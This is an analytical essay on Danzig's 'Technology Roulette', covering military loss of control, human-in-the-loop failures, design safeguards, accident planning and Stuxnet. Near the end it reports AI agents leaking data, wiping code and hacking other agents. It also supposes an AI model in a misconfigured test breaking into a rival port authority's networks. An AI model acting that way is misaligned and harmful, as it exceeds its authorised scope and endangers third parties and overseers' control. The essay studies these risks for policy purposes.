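# Richard Danzig's recommendations in "Technology Roulette" for managing loss of control of military technology

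## What the report argues and what it asks for

*Technology Roulette* (2018) is a report on the dangers of advanced military technology, including dangers to the country that owns it. Richard Danzig, a lawyer who served as US Secretary of the Navy from 1998 to 2001, wrote it for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. He addressed it to the American national security community. The report covers artificial intelligence (AI), synthetic biology (the engineering of living organisms) and autonomous systems, and draws on experience with the older technologies of nuclear weapons, aviation and digital information systems.

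The subtitle, *Managing Loss of Control as Many Militaries Pursue Technological Superiority*, contains the report's two central terms. Technological superiority is the US military's aim of having better technology than any potential adversary. Danzig uses "loss of control" for any case in which a technology has effects that its owners did not intend and cannot readily stop. He accepts superiority as a proper aim but objects that people treat it as the same thing as security.

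### Why superiority is not security

Danzig describes the military technologies as complex, opaque, novel and interactive. He expects them to produce accidents, meaning unintended harm from error or malfunction; sabotage, in which an opponent or insider deliberately corrupts or misuses a system; and emergent effects, which arise when systems interact with each other or with people in ways that nobody could foresee from the individual parts.

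Emergent effects are the hardest of these to picture. In a June 2018 interview with Sydney Freedberg for Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI*, Danzig cited August 1914 as a case of a technological system escaping the control of operators who only partly understood it. Railways, telegraphs and mass mobilization let each power field a huge army quickly, which pressed governments to move before their rivals did. No component had malfunctioned, but when the Kaiser asked whether Germany could fight Russia without also fighting France, his generals said no because nobody could rework the mobilization plans in time.

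The usual argument for superiority is that it deters attack. The threat of retaliation makes attacking a less attractive choice, but it doesn't deter accidents, because nobody chooses to have one. Danzig writes that deterrence "discourages malevolence, not inadvertence", by which he means intended and unintended harm. His argument is strong for accidents and emergent effects but weaker for sabotage, since a saboteur does choose to act and may fear reprisal.

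Danzig also holds that proliferation, the spread of a technology to other states or groups by copying, theft, sale or independent invention, almost always follows closely on innovation. As a technology spreads, the number of interacting systems grows, and much of the new destructive power ends up with militaries whose safety standards are probably lower, and less well funded, than American ones. He still thought proliferation was fast seven years later, when he said on the podcast ChinaTalk (*Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, recorded in July 2025) that people exaggerate the gaps between the United States and China in AI and that fast followers close them quickly.

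Together, these steps imply that progress towards superiority should raise the risk of losing control. Danzig adds that nobody can reliably estimate by how much, and that he sees no way to eliminate the risk or even to keep it from growing. Testing is part of the difficulty. Danzig told Breaking Defense that a carmaker can try out its software on public roads, but a military cannot rehearse what an enemy will do, because the enemy is trying to surprise it. A low failure rate in trials is therefore weak evidence of a low failure rate in war.

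How much of this risk comes from complexity is open to dispute. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, describes a failure of the Patriot, the US Army's air defense system, in which the computer lost precision in tracking missiles after running for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had already written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they doubted that operators would ever leave the computer on for so long. The study attributes the failure to a disconnect between the Army's users and its software contractors. Opacity hardly explains an accident whose cause was known and whose fix was already written. If many accidents are like this one, the risk can be reduced more than Danzig suggests in his bleakest sentences. That would strengthen the case for his recommendations, though it would also mean that complexity explains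 less of the risk than he thinks.

Danzig later urged the Defense Department, on ChinaTalk, to adopt AI for cyber operations quickly, because the first mover gains a large but temporary advantage. This is consistent with the 2018 report, in which he never asked the military to stop competing. But anyone following both pieces of advice has to weigh a few months' lead against some added chance of an accident, and Danzig himself says nobody can estimate that chance.

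### Two meanings of "loss of control"

In recent writing on AI, "loss of control" usually means something narrower. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, surveyed that literature and found that authors mostly mean losing control of the AI itself, where human oversight fails to constrain the system or, at the extreme, a capable system with the wrong goals takes over. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) borrows Danzig's phrase "technology roulette" for this danger and applies it to superintelligence, which it imagines as more capable than national militaries.

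Danzig's idea of loss of control includes failures that involve no AI, such as a pathogen escaping from a laboratory, a computer virus spreading beyond its target, or a missile battery shooting down an ally. A military AI that turned on its operators would also count, but Danzig told Freedberg that simple error was far more likely, whether by people, machines, or both compounding each other's mistakes.

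Chin and colleagues also want to broaden what "loss of control" means in AI. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control when an AI system merely disrupts something they depend on, even if the system doesn't gain control of anything. Their view is close to Danzig's, though he starts from unwanted effects rather than unmet goals.

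Someone worried about the narrow kind of loss of control will study the goals of AI systems and how to oversee them. Danzig also worries about how governments will react when something goes wrong. On ChinaTalk he imagined an AI cyberattack whose victim cannot tell whether the system has malfunctioned, has escaped like a germ from a laboratory, or is following a hostile state's orders. The victim's response to that uncertainty could do more damage than the original fault.

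### The human in the loop

Pentagon officials usually reassure people about autonomous weapons by saying that a human will stay in the loop, meaning that a person must approve a machine's action before it happens. Danzig considers this safeguard "of little and declining benefit". Much of the case for his recommendations rests on this claim, because better design and planning would be less necessary if human approval were a reliable check.

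Danzig gave his clearest illustration on ChinaTalk. Suppose a president has about 30 minutes to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons in response to an incoming attack. Nobody has seen a missile leave the ground. Satellites collect the data and models process it, and the president, who probably understands neither, hears the results from other people. By the time he has "a very few minutes" left, the machines may have largely determined his decision. Danzig concedes that the president can still ask himself whether it makes sense that this country would attack at this moment.

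A 1983 incident tests that concession. Stanislav Petrov, an officer in the Soviet air defense forces, correctly judged that a computer warning of an American nuclear attack was false. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, attributes his decision to a guess and gut instinct. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* attributes it to his understanding of the limits of machine analysis, and notes that he had 30 minutes. On either account, he relied on something the computer had not given him. Kania adds that an officer who simply trusted the system might have started a nuclear war.

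The Petrov case makes "little benefit" hard to accept without qualification, because a check that seldom works is still very valuable if it occasionally stops a nuclear war. "Declining" is easier to defend. Petrov had time and doubts, and people have less of both when machines are faster and more trusted. Psychologists call the loss of doubt automation bias, which *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, even against contradictory information.

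The Breaking Defense article discusses two more cases alongside Danzig's argument: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the loss of Air France Flight 447. Freedberg appears to have chosen both himself, since he had used them a year earlier in *Artificial Stupidity* (2017), an article on what goes wrong when machines hand control back to people. They are still a fair test of the claim.

A Patriot battery uses radar to find and identify targets and a computer to manage missile launches against them. Brookings' *Understanding the Errors Introduced by Military AI Applications* reports that the manufacturer describes its operation as automated with a human override. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one battery's computer classified a British Tornado jet as hostile. The operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact and did not override the decision to fire, and both crewmen died.

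The Army responded by ordering launchers onto standby, so that firing would require a deliberate step by a person. Then a tactical director told his units to bring their launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare. The change of status set off an automatic engagement, and the missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F-18. The director either did not know that the command would have this effect or forgot it under pressure, according to an account that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) quotes in an April 2026 policy paper. CNAS's *Patriot Wars* (2017), by the Army engineering psychologist John Hawley, attributes the two shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

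Strictly speaking, the Tornado case involved a human *on* the loop, someone who supervises and can intervene while the system acts by default. It shows that a veto does little good when the person has no time to use it, but leaves open whether requiring prior approval would have worked better. The F-18 case is stronger evidence against relying on human control, because the Army had deliberately added a human step, and it failed because the person taking it misunderstood what his own command would do.

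The Air France 447 crash was a different kind of failure. In June 2009 a minor sensor fault made the autopilot switch itself off over the Atlantic, returning the aircraft to manual control without warning. The junior pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, which the normal computerized protections would have prevented, and all 228 people on board died. Freedberg faults both the design and the training. The pilot was the autopilot's backup rather than a check on its decisions, and he had to take over at the worst moment after a long stretch with little to do. Patriot crews face the same problem. Freedberg's earlier article quotes General Michael Vane, who after the 2003 shootdowns described "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic". The crash supports Danzig's distrust of the human safeguard, but it also suggests that better training and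 handovers could help, which "little and declining" does not quite convey.

By 2026 there was more evidence for Danzig's view. ARI concludes that in combat, human supervision of autonomous weapons becomes rubber-stamping. Older systems such as the Patriot followed fixed rules, so engineers could at least work out afterwards why they had failed. Machine-learning systems derive their rules from data and can give wrong answers with high confidence in settings unlike those they were trained on. The Pentagon's Maven targeting software, trained mostly on Middle Eastern imagery, was of little use in Ukraine until its developers added satellite pictures of the terrain there. ARI also cites reports that commercial AI running within Maven sped up target selection in the 2026 war with Iran, but considers it unclear whether human analysts had the capacity to assess the system's recommendations.

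Yet ARI and Danzig draw opposite lessons. ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. It says people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven. The five-second minimum is hard to reconcile with ARI's own claim that the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless with ten seconds or less, as in the Patriot shootdowns. The rule would also exempt time-critical defensive systems, which could well include the Patriot. ARI admits that the rule guarantees nothing, but calls it a precondition for real oversight.

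A weak safeguard can also do harm by making people feel safe. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that relying on a human in the loop creates a "false sense of security". Danzig does not propose removing the human, but he told Breaking Defense that designers should recognize that "we can't rely on the human as much as we'd like to think" and should build the machine from the start with possible failures in mind.

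### What Danzig asks for

CNAS's page for the report's launch (2018) counts five recommendations. The executive summary groups what Danzig wants into three tasks:

- Designing: the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies should give more weight to features that limit the damage when a system fails and help people recover from it, and should do so before anyone depends on the system, because adding control later is very costly and perhaps impossible.
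- Planning: the United States should presume that accidents, emergent effects and sabotage will happen to it, and should move some of the effort it spends on preparing for malevolence to preparing for inadvertence.
- Cooperating: the United States should work with its opponents as well as its allies on reporting systems, shared controls, common contingency plans, norms and treaties, because a pathogen or computer virus that one country releases by accident can harm all the others.

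The design task includes off switches, outside teams that look for weaknesses, and a set of questions that the intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, asks before it starts a program. Danzig calls cooperation the most demanding of the three and models it on Cold War arms control.

Danzig claims only that more attention can "dampen the likely increase in accidents" and soften the consequences of those that occur. This modesty follows from his argument, but it makes the recommendations hard to evaluate. If nobody can estimate the risk in the first place, a decade with few accidents might mean that the measures worked or only that the military was lucky. It is easier to determine whether anyone has carried out the recommendations.

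## Designing military technology so that its failures can be limited

Danzig asks the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to judge a weapon not only by how well and how efficiently it works, as engineers usually do, but also by how far the damage spreads when it fails and how quickly people can recover. In practice, somebody has to decide before a system is built how to stop it, who may stop it and what will still work afterwards. An outsider could check whether an agency has done this by asking to see the stop mechanism work during a simulated malfunction.

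Danzig uses the safeguards on nuclear weapons as his model. Breaking Defense notes that the United States once accidentally dropped two nuclear bombs on North Carolina, and neither detonated. But Danzig thinks nuclear weapons were easier to control than AI or gene-edited organisms, because a bomb cannot copy itself or rewrite its own controls.

### Why the work has to come early

Danzig's evidence is the insecurity of digital systems, which people came to depend on before making them safe. In an earlier CNAS report, *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2014), he argued that the features that make computers powerful also make their users less secure, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Report Warns of Inherent Risks in Cyber Technology*. Networks that help people collaborate also let intruders in. Storing data in one place makes work more efficient but greatly increases what a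 single attack can steal or corrupt. Removing such a weakness later means giving up some of the benefit, and by then people have organized their work around it.

This is only one example, and a technology with a more isolated defect might be easier to repair. There is some broader support, though. *Machine Failing* cites a study of military aviation mishaps that found 70 to 90 percent of the decisions that mattered for safety were made at the concept stage. John Hawley, the Army psychologist who studied the Patriot, similarly wrote that by the time operators get to test an automated system, most of the freedom to change its design has gone.

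### The six questions

Danzig's report reproduces the questions that IARPA, under its director Jason Matheny, asked before starting a program. The list has no pass mark, so how to respond to a bad answer is a matter of judgment.

1. *How long would a major rival need to turn the technology into a weapon after learning of it, and how long would a terrorist group with al-Qaeda's resources in the 2000s need?* This should catch programs whose lead will be short, or which would give a small group a power it could never have developed alone. If terrorists could follow within a year or two, the agency needs a very good reason to go first.
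2. *If the technology leaked or someone stole or copied it, would the United States regret having developed it, and would any of its head start survive?* Some weapons are worth having only while nobody else has them. Regret combined with no lasting advantage is the clearest case for stopping.
3. *How could foreign intelligence services misread the program, and what would make that less likely?* A defensive project can look like preparation for an attack and provoke a rival into starting its own. A worrying answer will usually change how openly the agency runs the program, but if no explanation would be believable, the agency should reconsider.
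4. *Can defenses come before the offensive capability, or alongside it?* This is a question about sequence. If a defense is possible but unfinished, the offensive work should wait. If no defense is possible, perhaps the work should not begin.
5. *Can designers make the technology harder to steal, copy and mass-produce?* If so, the agency should write those features into the requirements. If not, it should assume that others will obtain the technology and decide on that basis.
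6. *What could a red team do to help answer these questions, and whose opinion would the program manager respect?* A red team is a group assigned to look for weaknesses from an opponent's or outsider's viewpoint. Program managers are judging their own proposals, so they need someone to contradict them. A manager who cannot name a critic worth hearing is not ready to start.

An IARPA interviewee gave a slightly different set of questions in The Cipher Brief's *Getting the Intelligence Edge with High Risk High Payoff Research*. They included whether built-in safeguards would stop anyone from using a leaked version of the technology against the United States, and whether misuse could be catastrophic. IARPA also weighed the advantages and disadvantages of secrecy before any program began, according to Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future*. Secrecy makes theft harder, but it leaves fewer people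 who might notice a flaw.

Nearly all of the six questions on the list concern other people stealing, copying or misreading the technology. Nobody has to say what would happen if it malfunctioned in American hands, or how they would stop it. This omission is odd, because Danzig complains in the same report that the military prepares too much for deliberate harm and too little for unintended harm. A seventh question about how to stop the technology and recover from a failure would fit his recommendation better than most of the existing six.

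The answers may also be poor guesses. IFP's *How DARPA Can Anticipate Downside Risk* proposes that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the military's counterpart to IARPA, add probabilistic forecasting to its risk assessments and give program managers new guidance. Forecasters could at least check their accuracy on questions such as how soon a rival will copy a technology. Such questions are easier than estimating the overall risk of losing control, which Danzig thinks nobody can do reliably.

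### Stuxnet and its expiry date

Danzig cites Stuxnet as a technology with a built-in off switch. Stuxnet was a self-spreading computer program that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The journalist David Sanger, citing White House sources, reported that the United States and Israel had made it. Stuxnet predates the IARPA list, but the list's questions are still useful for examining it.

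Stuxnet's design only partly limited how quickly others could develop similar weapons. Its makers had tailored it to one target, so someone who stole it could not simply aim it at another. But once it had spread, anyone with an infected computer could study it. Schneier (2013), in *More on Stuxnet*, quotes an analysis that calls it "a useful blueprint to future attackers".

Whether Stuxnet's makers should regret it depends partly on what they gained. *A Fierce Domain Stuxnet*, an account of the operation, estimates that it damaged nearly 1,000 of Iran's about 9,000 centrifuges, which did not cripple the country's enrichment. That seems a modest gain for showing every other state what such a weapon could do, although delaying a nuclear program may be very valuable.

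Foreign intelligence services were unlikely to misread Stuxnet's purpose at Natanz, because it was an attack. The danger was that a third country would find the program on its own computers and conclude that it was the target. Defense was even harder, because protecting American factories would have meant telling manufacturers about the weaknesses Stuxnet relied on, and their repairs could have protected Natanz too. Agencies that build cyber weapons constantly face this conflict, and IARPA's fourth question draws attention to it but doesn't resolve it.

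The fifth question is about barriers to copying, and an off switch does not provide one. People can still read a program's code after an expiry date has stopped it from spreading. A red team might have pointed this out and asked what would happen outside Natanz, though the project was so secret that its makers could have consulted very few outsiders.

Lemos (2012), in *Stuxnet Includes Expiration Date to Halt Spread of Malware*, reported that Stuxnet's code contained an end date of June 24, 2012, after which it stopped spreading through USB sticks. According to the security company Kaspersky, its makers first released it on June 23, 2009, which gave it three years and a day to spread this way. Another security company, Symantec, estimated in its *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* that Stuxnet had infected about 100,000 computers by late September 2010, roughly 60 percent of them in Iran. About 40,000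 infected computers were therefore in other countries 21 months before the end date.

Stuxnet's built-in end date limited how long it could spread but did little to limit how far. A Kaspersky researcher read the date as the "end date of the mission", which suggests a planned end to the operation more than an emergency safeguard. Another built-in limit probably did more to protect bystanders. Stuxnet was designed to interfere only with particular industrial equipment, so most infections caused no physical damage.

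### Genetic switches, red teams and a halt order

DARPA's Safe Genes program applied the off switch to biology. Its researchers sought ways to control edited DNA, for example by inserting genes that suppress the rest when a certain enzyme triggers them. They also sought ways to remove engineered genes from a population and restore its original genetic state. This goes further than Stuxnet's shutoff date, which left the infected computers as they were. But living things mutate, and an organism whose switch has broken may keep reproducing after the others have stopped. Researchers would have to show that a switch still works after many generations.

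Danzig also wants agencies to use red teams extensively, to bring in outside views and counter groupthink. A red team needs freedom to surprise people. *Machine Failing* describes US Navy trials in the 1980s of Aegis, a system that tracks and engages aircraft. Crews in those trials could work out roughly when and where threats would appear and what type they would be, and government auditors criticized the trials for this. To show that it uses red teams properly, an agency should be able to point to designs it changed because of their findings.

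In the civilian world, companies that run AI models on their own computers can similarly build in a central command to halt a model. Unlike an expiry date, this command lets people respond to problems they did not foresee.

A halt order works only if it reaches the system in time. Stuxnet's makers did not control the machines it infected, and a drone may lose contact with its commander. A Patriot crew has very little time to decide whether to fire, so the order might come too late. Weapons like these need limits that work without a message from headquarters, which means restricting in advance where, when and against what they can act.

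### Are the failures really a matter of procurement?

Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who wrote *Machine Failing*, thinks much of the trouble begins with how the military buys software. The Pentagon has traditionally used the "waterfall" method, in which officials set the requirements, a contractor builds to them, and operators give feedback near the end, when changes are expensive.

Danzig's simplest case is the Patriot timing fault from the previous section, which he blames on poor contact between soldiers and contractors. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, the fault let an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 American soldiers.

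In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. Years earlier Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA with combat experience on older ships, had argued for a display that would show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. His managers had some reasonable objections, such as limited screen space, and his supervisor said the Navy had never requested it. Without the display, operators in combat had to compare altitude readings from different times and calculate the change themselves.

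The 2003 Patriot shootdowns followed a similar pattern. The Patriot had already confused friends with enemies in training exercises, and in 2005 a Defense Science Board task force was "puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a robust fix. But Ding concedes that one cause of the F-18's loss was hard to predict. When several Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create false missile tracks, an emergent effect in Danzig's sense.

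The destroyer USS John S. McCain hit an oil tanker in 2017, and ten sailors died. The Navy had replaced mechanical throttles with touch screens without consulting its own experts on how people use equipment. The captain did not understand some of the automated functions, so he had become used to running the navigation system in backup mode. That mode removed built-in safeguards and let crew in different parts of the ship take over the steering.

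Ding's counterexample is the 2021 Kabul airlift. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit that continually revises its programs with their users, had made the planning tool. When the number of flights overwhelmed the tool, the team had fixes working within 12 hours.

An off switch would have helped in few of these cases. At Dhahran, the harm came from a defense that failed to intercept, so switching it off would have left the barracks just as exposed. A red team would have helped only if someone had to act on its findings, because people already knew about several of the faults. The McCain accident raises another problem for Danzig's recommendations, because a fallback mode, which a designer might add to make recovery easier, contributed to it. Designers need to test fallback modes with real crews as thoroughly as they test normal modes.

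Ding agrees with Danzig that the important safety decisions come early, but shows that early attention does little good unless operators take part. The Kabul case suggests that late changes can be less difficult if a system is built for revision. Ding's evidence is limited, however. All his cases are American, and the only success covers a single mission, in which a software fault risked diverting a flight rather than launching a missile. Ding himself doubts that continual revision suits nuclear command and control.

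### The cost in speed

Consulting operators, running red teams and building in limits all take time, but Danzig also urges speed. In a 2025 paper for the research organization RAND, *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity and National Security*, he argued for "the fierce urgency of now". On ChinaTalk, he called the first mover's advantage "significant but perishable". That advantage applies to defending software as well as attacking it.

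In defense, moving fast is compatible with reducing risk, because a military that repairs its software before an enemy can attack it is less vulnerable to sabotage. Danzig also wants more officials with real expertise in AI, who are needed to design good safeguards. He told ChinaTalk that if the government does not work out how to control powerful AI now, it will be "desperate to figure it out later" in a crisis. He made much the same argument about design in 2018.

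They fit less well for offense. Danzig also sees an advantage in planting exploits in opponents' systems early to deter them. Under IARPA's second question, a temporary advantage counts against a program, because the rival catches up while the risks of copying and escape remain. Danzig could answer that a temporary advantage is still worth having if it prevents a war. But an agency that accepts this reasoning should apply the six questions more strictly to an offensive tool than to a defensive one, even though urgency will push it to do the opposite.

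A separate RAND paper on competition in AI argues that safety and competitive advantage don't always conflict. If AI accidents seriously harm early adopters, those who adopt later but manage the risks better could end up ahead. This is plausible in a long peacetime rivalry, but in a war the side that waited may lose before it can catch up.

### US rules in late 2026

Much of Danzig's advice about design already exists as Pentagon policy. The 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomous weapons, requires realistic testing and requires designers to minimize both the likelihood and the consequences of failures. A weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must stop or get input from an operator. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them.

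But the directive does not cover cyber weapons, so it would not apply to a new Stuxnet. It also does not cover systems that are not themselves weapons, which seem to include software that only suggests targets. Supervised systems that defend bases and ships against fast attacks are exempt from the senior review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

Testing also requires enough staff. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size. Danzig's advice would require more testing as AI spreads through the military, and strict rules are less effective if few people can check compliance.

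Congress could add requirements through the defense bill for fiscal 2027. Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reported that the committee approved its version in early June, and Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported Senate action the following month. On October 22, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged lawmakers to include robust guardrails on safety, ethics and legal obligations. By Danzig's standard, the new rules would help most if they covered cyber weapons and target-selection software, and if Congress also paid for people to test these systems.

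## Planning for accidents and failures that no one foresaw

Danzig asks the military to assume that the United States will suffer accidents, emergent effects and sabotage, and to plan how to cope with them. He told Breaking Defense that "error is as important as malevolence," and he would move some of the "immense energy" that the military spends preparing for malicious acts to preparing for accidents and errors.

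In the executive summary published by CNAS, Danzig does not say how much effort to shift to planning for unforeseen accidents, which office should do it or what method it should use. Not naming an office is probably the most serious omission. He told ChinaTalk that the Pentagon gives cyber operations too little weight because the existing services focus on land, sea, air and space. Planning for accidents has the same problem, because every service prepares for enemies and none exists mainly to prepare for accidents.

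Exercises would be an easy place to start. A fleet that already rehearses losing its communications to an enemy could also rehearse losing them with no enemy involved, without telling the officers which cause they are facing. An outsider could then count how many of a year's major exercises begin with a failure on the military's own side.

Some existing preparations cover both deliberate and accidental harm. As Under Secretary of the Navy in the 1990s, Danzig pushed for vaccinating some troops against anthrax. He was worried about biological warfare, but a vaccine also helps against anthrax that leaks from a laboratory. Planning for deliberate harm differs from planning for accidents mainly in how to treat whoever caused the harm.

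### Preparing for consequences instead of causes

In 2007 eight F-22 fighters lost navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications when they crossed the international date line. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) attributes this to a software malfunction and adds that error-free software is unrealistic outside very narrow uses. A squadron is unlikely to have planned for a failure caused by crossing the date line, but it can plan for losing navigation over an ocean. Much of that plan will be the same whether the cause is a software fault, a broken satellite link or a hacker.

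Planners can therefore sort failures by what they do:

| Consequence | Example | What to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| A service stops | The F-22s lose navigation | A way to do the job without it |
| A system gives false information | The Soviet missile warning of 1983 | A second source that does not share its data or software |
| A system acts when nobody meant it to | A Patriot battery shoots down a US Navy F-18 | A way to stop it, and someone on duty who may do so |
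| Something spreads beyond its target | Stuxnet infects computers outside Iran | A way to isolate it, and contacts among those it may reach |
| The harm is far larger than predicted | A US nuclear test at Bikini Atoll exposes over 600 people to fallout | Safety margins well beyond the forecast |

This method has limits. In *Driving in the Dark* (2011), an earlier paper on prediction, Danzig thought it sensible to plan for several possible futures, but warned that predictions would still go wrong and recommended giving priority to the most adaptable equipment. For accidents, that favors spare radios and broadly trained crews over long scripts. Systems can also fail together, as they did on the F-22s, so a plan for lost navigation may not work if it depends on the radio.

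### Noticing the failure and stopping its spread

Some failures are obvious at once, but in others it is hard to say when people lost control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a playbook for the AI safety organization Apollo Research, call this a "creeping problem". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (2025) explains that these problems arise when weaknesses build up in the arrangements for controlling a system, often for a long time, until some event exposes several of them at once. Regular audits and a review of every change to the system can find the weaknesses earlier, and a lack of audits is itself a warning sign.

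A serious plan gives a particular officer the power to declare an emergency on incomplete evidence. Google's guidance on incident response recommends choosing the core team and its roles when preparing the plan. In the military, the responsibility should belong to a post, with a proper handover, because officers move on. Danzig complains that they spend only two or three years at Cyber Command before returning to their main careers. To rehearse declaring an emergency, someone can introduce a fault unannounced and time how long the staff take to notice. The staff also need a way to detect faults that doesn't depend on the faulty system's own reports.

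Next they have to contain the failure. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper, Jackson (2026) recommends limiting how fast AI agents can act and giving operators ways to block agents' traffic while other traffic continues. He points out that one customer's misbehaving AI is difficult to tell apart from everyone else's systems in a shared data center. An operator who can only shut down the whole building will probably hesitate, so a selective stop is more likely to be used in time. Whoever has this power should practice using it on the real equipment, including when the network is down.

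### Accident or attack

The hardest step is to find out what kind of event has occurred. In the AI cyberattack that Danzig imagined on ChinaTalk, the victim could be facing a malfunction, an escape or a deliberate attack. If the AI has malfunctioned, its owner can probably repair it and needs to hear about the problem. If it has escaped, the owner may be unable to stop it alone. If the attack is deliberate, asking the owner for help is useless, and the victim may want to retaliate. Mistaking an accident for an attack could start a war, while a victim that treats an attack as an accident could give the attacker details of its defenses and encourage another attempt.

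Technical evidence often can't settle which of the three explanations is right, even if it shows what a program did and who built it. Older cyber weapons contained clues to their makers' intentions. Stuxnet, for instance, was so narrowly targeted that it was hard to regard as a stray program. But an AI agent may choose targets as it goes, so its choices are weaker evidence of what its owner wanted. Investigators can also look at whether the owner shuts the system down when told about it, whether the attack coincides with a political crisis, and whether the intruder took anything the owner would find useful, though a careful attacker could fake some of these clues.

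There may also be little time to decide. A cyber weapon can become useless once the enemy repairs the flaw it exploits, which Breaking Defense notes creates pressure to "use it or lose it". Accidents have caused crises between major powers before. *Machine Failing* reports that faults in computerized warning systems caused many nuclear near misses during the Cold War, and describes an accident at sea as one of the most likely triggers of a conflict between the United States and China.

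A government can reduce the pressure by separating urgent decisions from those that can wait. Disconnecting infected machines makes sense under all three explanations, but retaliation makes sense only if the attack was deliberate. Officials could agree beforehand on the steps they will take without knowing the cause, and on the evidence they need before going further. An attacker might exploit this patience by disguising its attack as an accident. That risk is easier to accept if the country could still retaliate effectively after a delay.

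For this step, one official should be assigned to argue that the event was an accident while others argue that it was an attack. In some rehearsals the evidence should stay ambiguous to the end, since officers who always learn the answer will come to expect one. Investigators also need to be able to work without AI. In a hypothetical scenario from Breaking Defense, a security system wrongly attributes a North Korean attack on the American power grid to Russia. Anyone relying on that system to identify the attacker would retaliate against the wrong country.

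### A hypothetical escape from a test

AI agents already cause accidents. Jackson lists news reports of agents that leaked sensitive information, wiped companies' code and hacked other agents inside a firm. He notes that such incidents have so far mostly harmed the people or organizations that caused them. A military accident could more easily harm another state.

Suppose that a military laboratory is testing how well an AI model can break into computer networks. The staff tell the model that it is in a simulation, but a faulty setting has connected it to the internet. The model ignores signs that its surroundings are real and breaks into the computers of a port authority in a rival state, without trying to hide.

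All three explanations would partly apply to this accident. The model would be carrying out an assigned cyber task, the faulty connection would have let it out of the test, and its recklessness would be a kind of malfunction.

The rival would see a skilled intrusion from a military network but not the faulty setting or the instruction that described everything as a simulation, so it would most naturally conclude that it was under attack. The lack of concealment might be slight evidence of an accident, because spies usually hide, but the rival could also read it as a show of strength.

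The military could offer its test records as proof, but the records would reveal what the model can do and which weaknesses it exploits. Officials would therefore want to hold some back, and the rival would reasonably wonder what was missing. A government might believe one story about a misconfigured test, but probably not several in a row. If governments accepted such stories easily, attackers would start using them to disguise deliberate attacks.

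The military might also have only hours to explain itself. A laboratory could prepare by recording its test setup separately from the model's methods, so that it could release the setup without revealing the methods.

### Telling those affected, restoring service and learning

Warnings go out faster if an official has advance permission to admit a fault before the investigation is over. That official needs a current list of people to call, including the owners of systems the failure may reach, and a way to call them that does not depend on the damaged network. Rehearsals should include real calls, because contact lists go out of date. Rival governments need to set up a channel for these warnings before an accident happens.

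To restore service, Jackson advises keeping ways to run infrastructure without AI, such as manual operation, even though they are less efficient and cost money to maintain. Failures are extremely difficult to fix in a system that has been redesigned so that it cannot work without AI. Crews should run the manual version long enough to discover what they have forgotten, because a backup mode can add to confusion, as it did in the collision of the USS John S. McCain. Someone also has to decide when the repaired system is safe to use again, preferably a person who is not under pressure to meet its schedule.

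The last step is to learn from the failure. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization* cites the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who considers it a mistake to fix only the event that set off an accident. Investigators should ask why the organization designed, ran or maintained its controls badly. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 illustrate her point, since the Army's remedy for the first did not prevent the second. An investigator from outside the unit is more likely to find these causes. Repeating the original rehearsal would show whether the remedy works.

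### Two later planning proposals

The Apollo playbook mostly covers what to do before an AI system fails. Stix and colleagues would limit where people deploy the system, what resources it can access and what it may do with them. They contrast a military AI that only transcribes archives with one that helps select targets, and they would reject any AI in direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever its benefits.

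The playbook also has a scale for the severity of failures. A "deviation" does limited harm, a "bounded" loss of control does great damage but people can eventually contain it, and a "strict" loss of control is permanent, such as human extinction. The scale could help officials decide which failures need a national response. But the playbook measures severity by economic impact, so a break-in that did little economic damage but looked like an act of war would rank low. Given Danzig's concerns, officials should separately judge how badly others might misread the event.

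Stix and colleagues give Danzig's presumption of failure more support. They argue that even AI systems with exactly the intended goals would sometimes malfunction, and that nobody could prove in advance that they wouldn't. They call every deployment of a sufficiently capable and well-connected system "a roll of the dice". Small risks add up over many deployments. If each deployment had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, a thousand deployments would have about a 63 percent chance of at least one disaster. The one-in-a-thousand figure is only an illustration, since their playbook contains no estimate of the risk. They call for emergency response plans but don't work out the steps.

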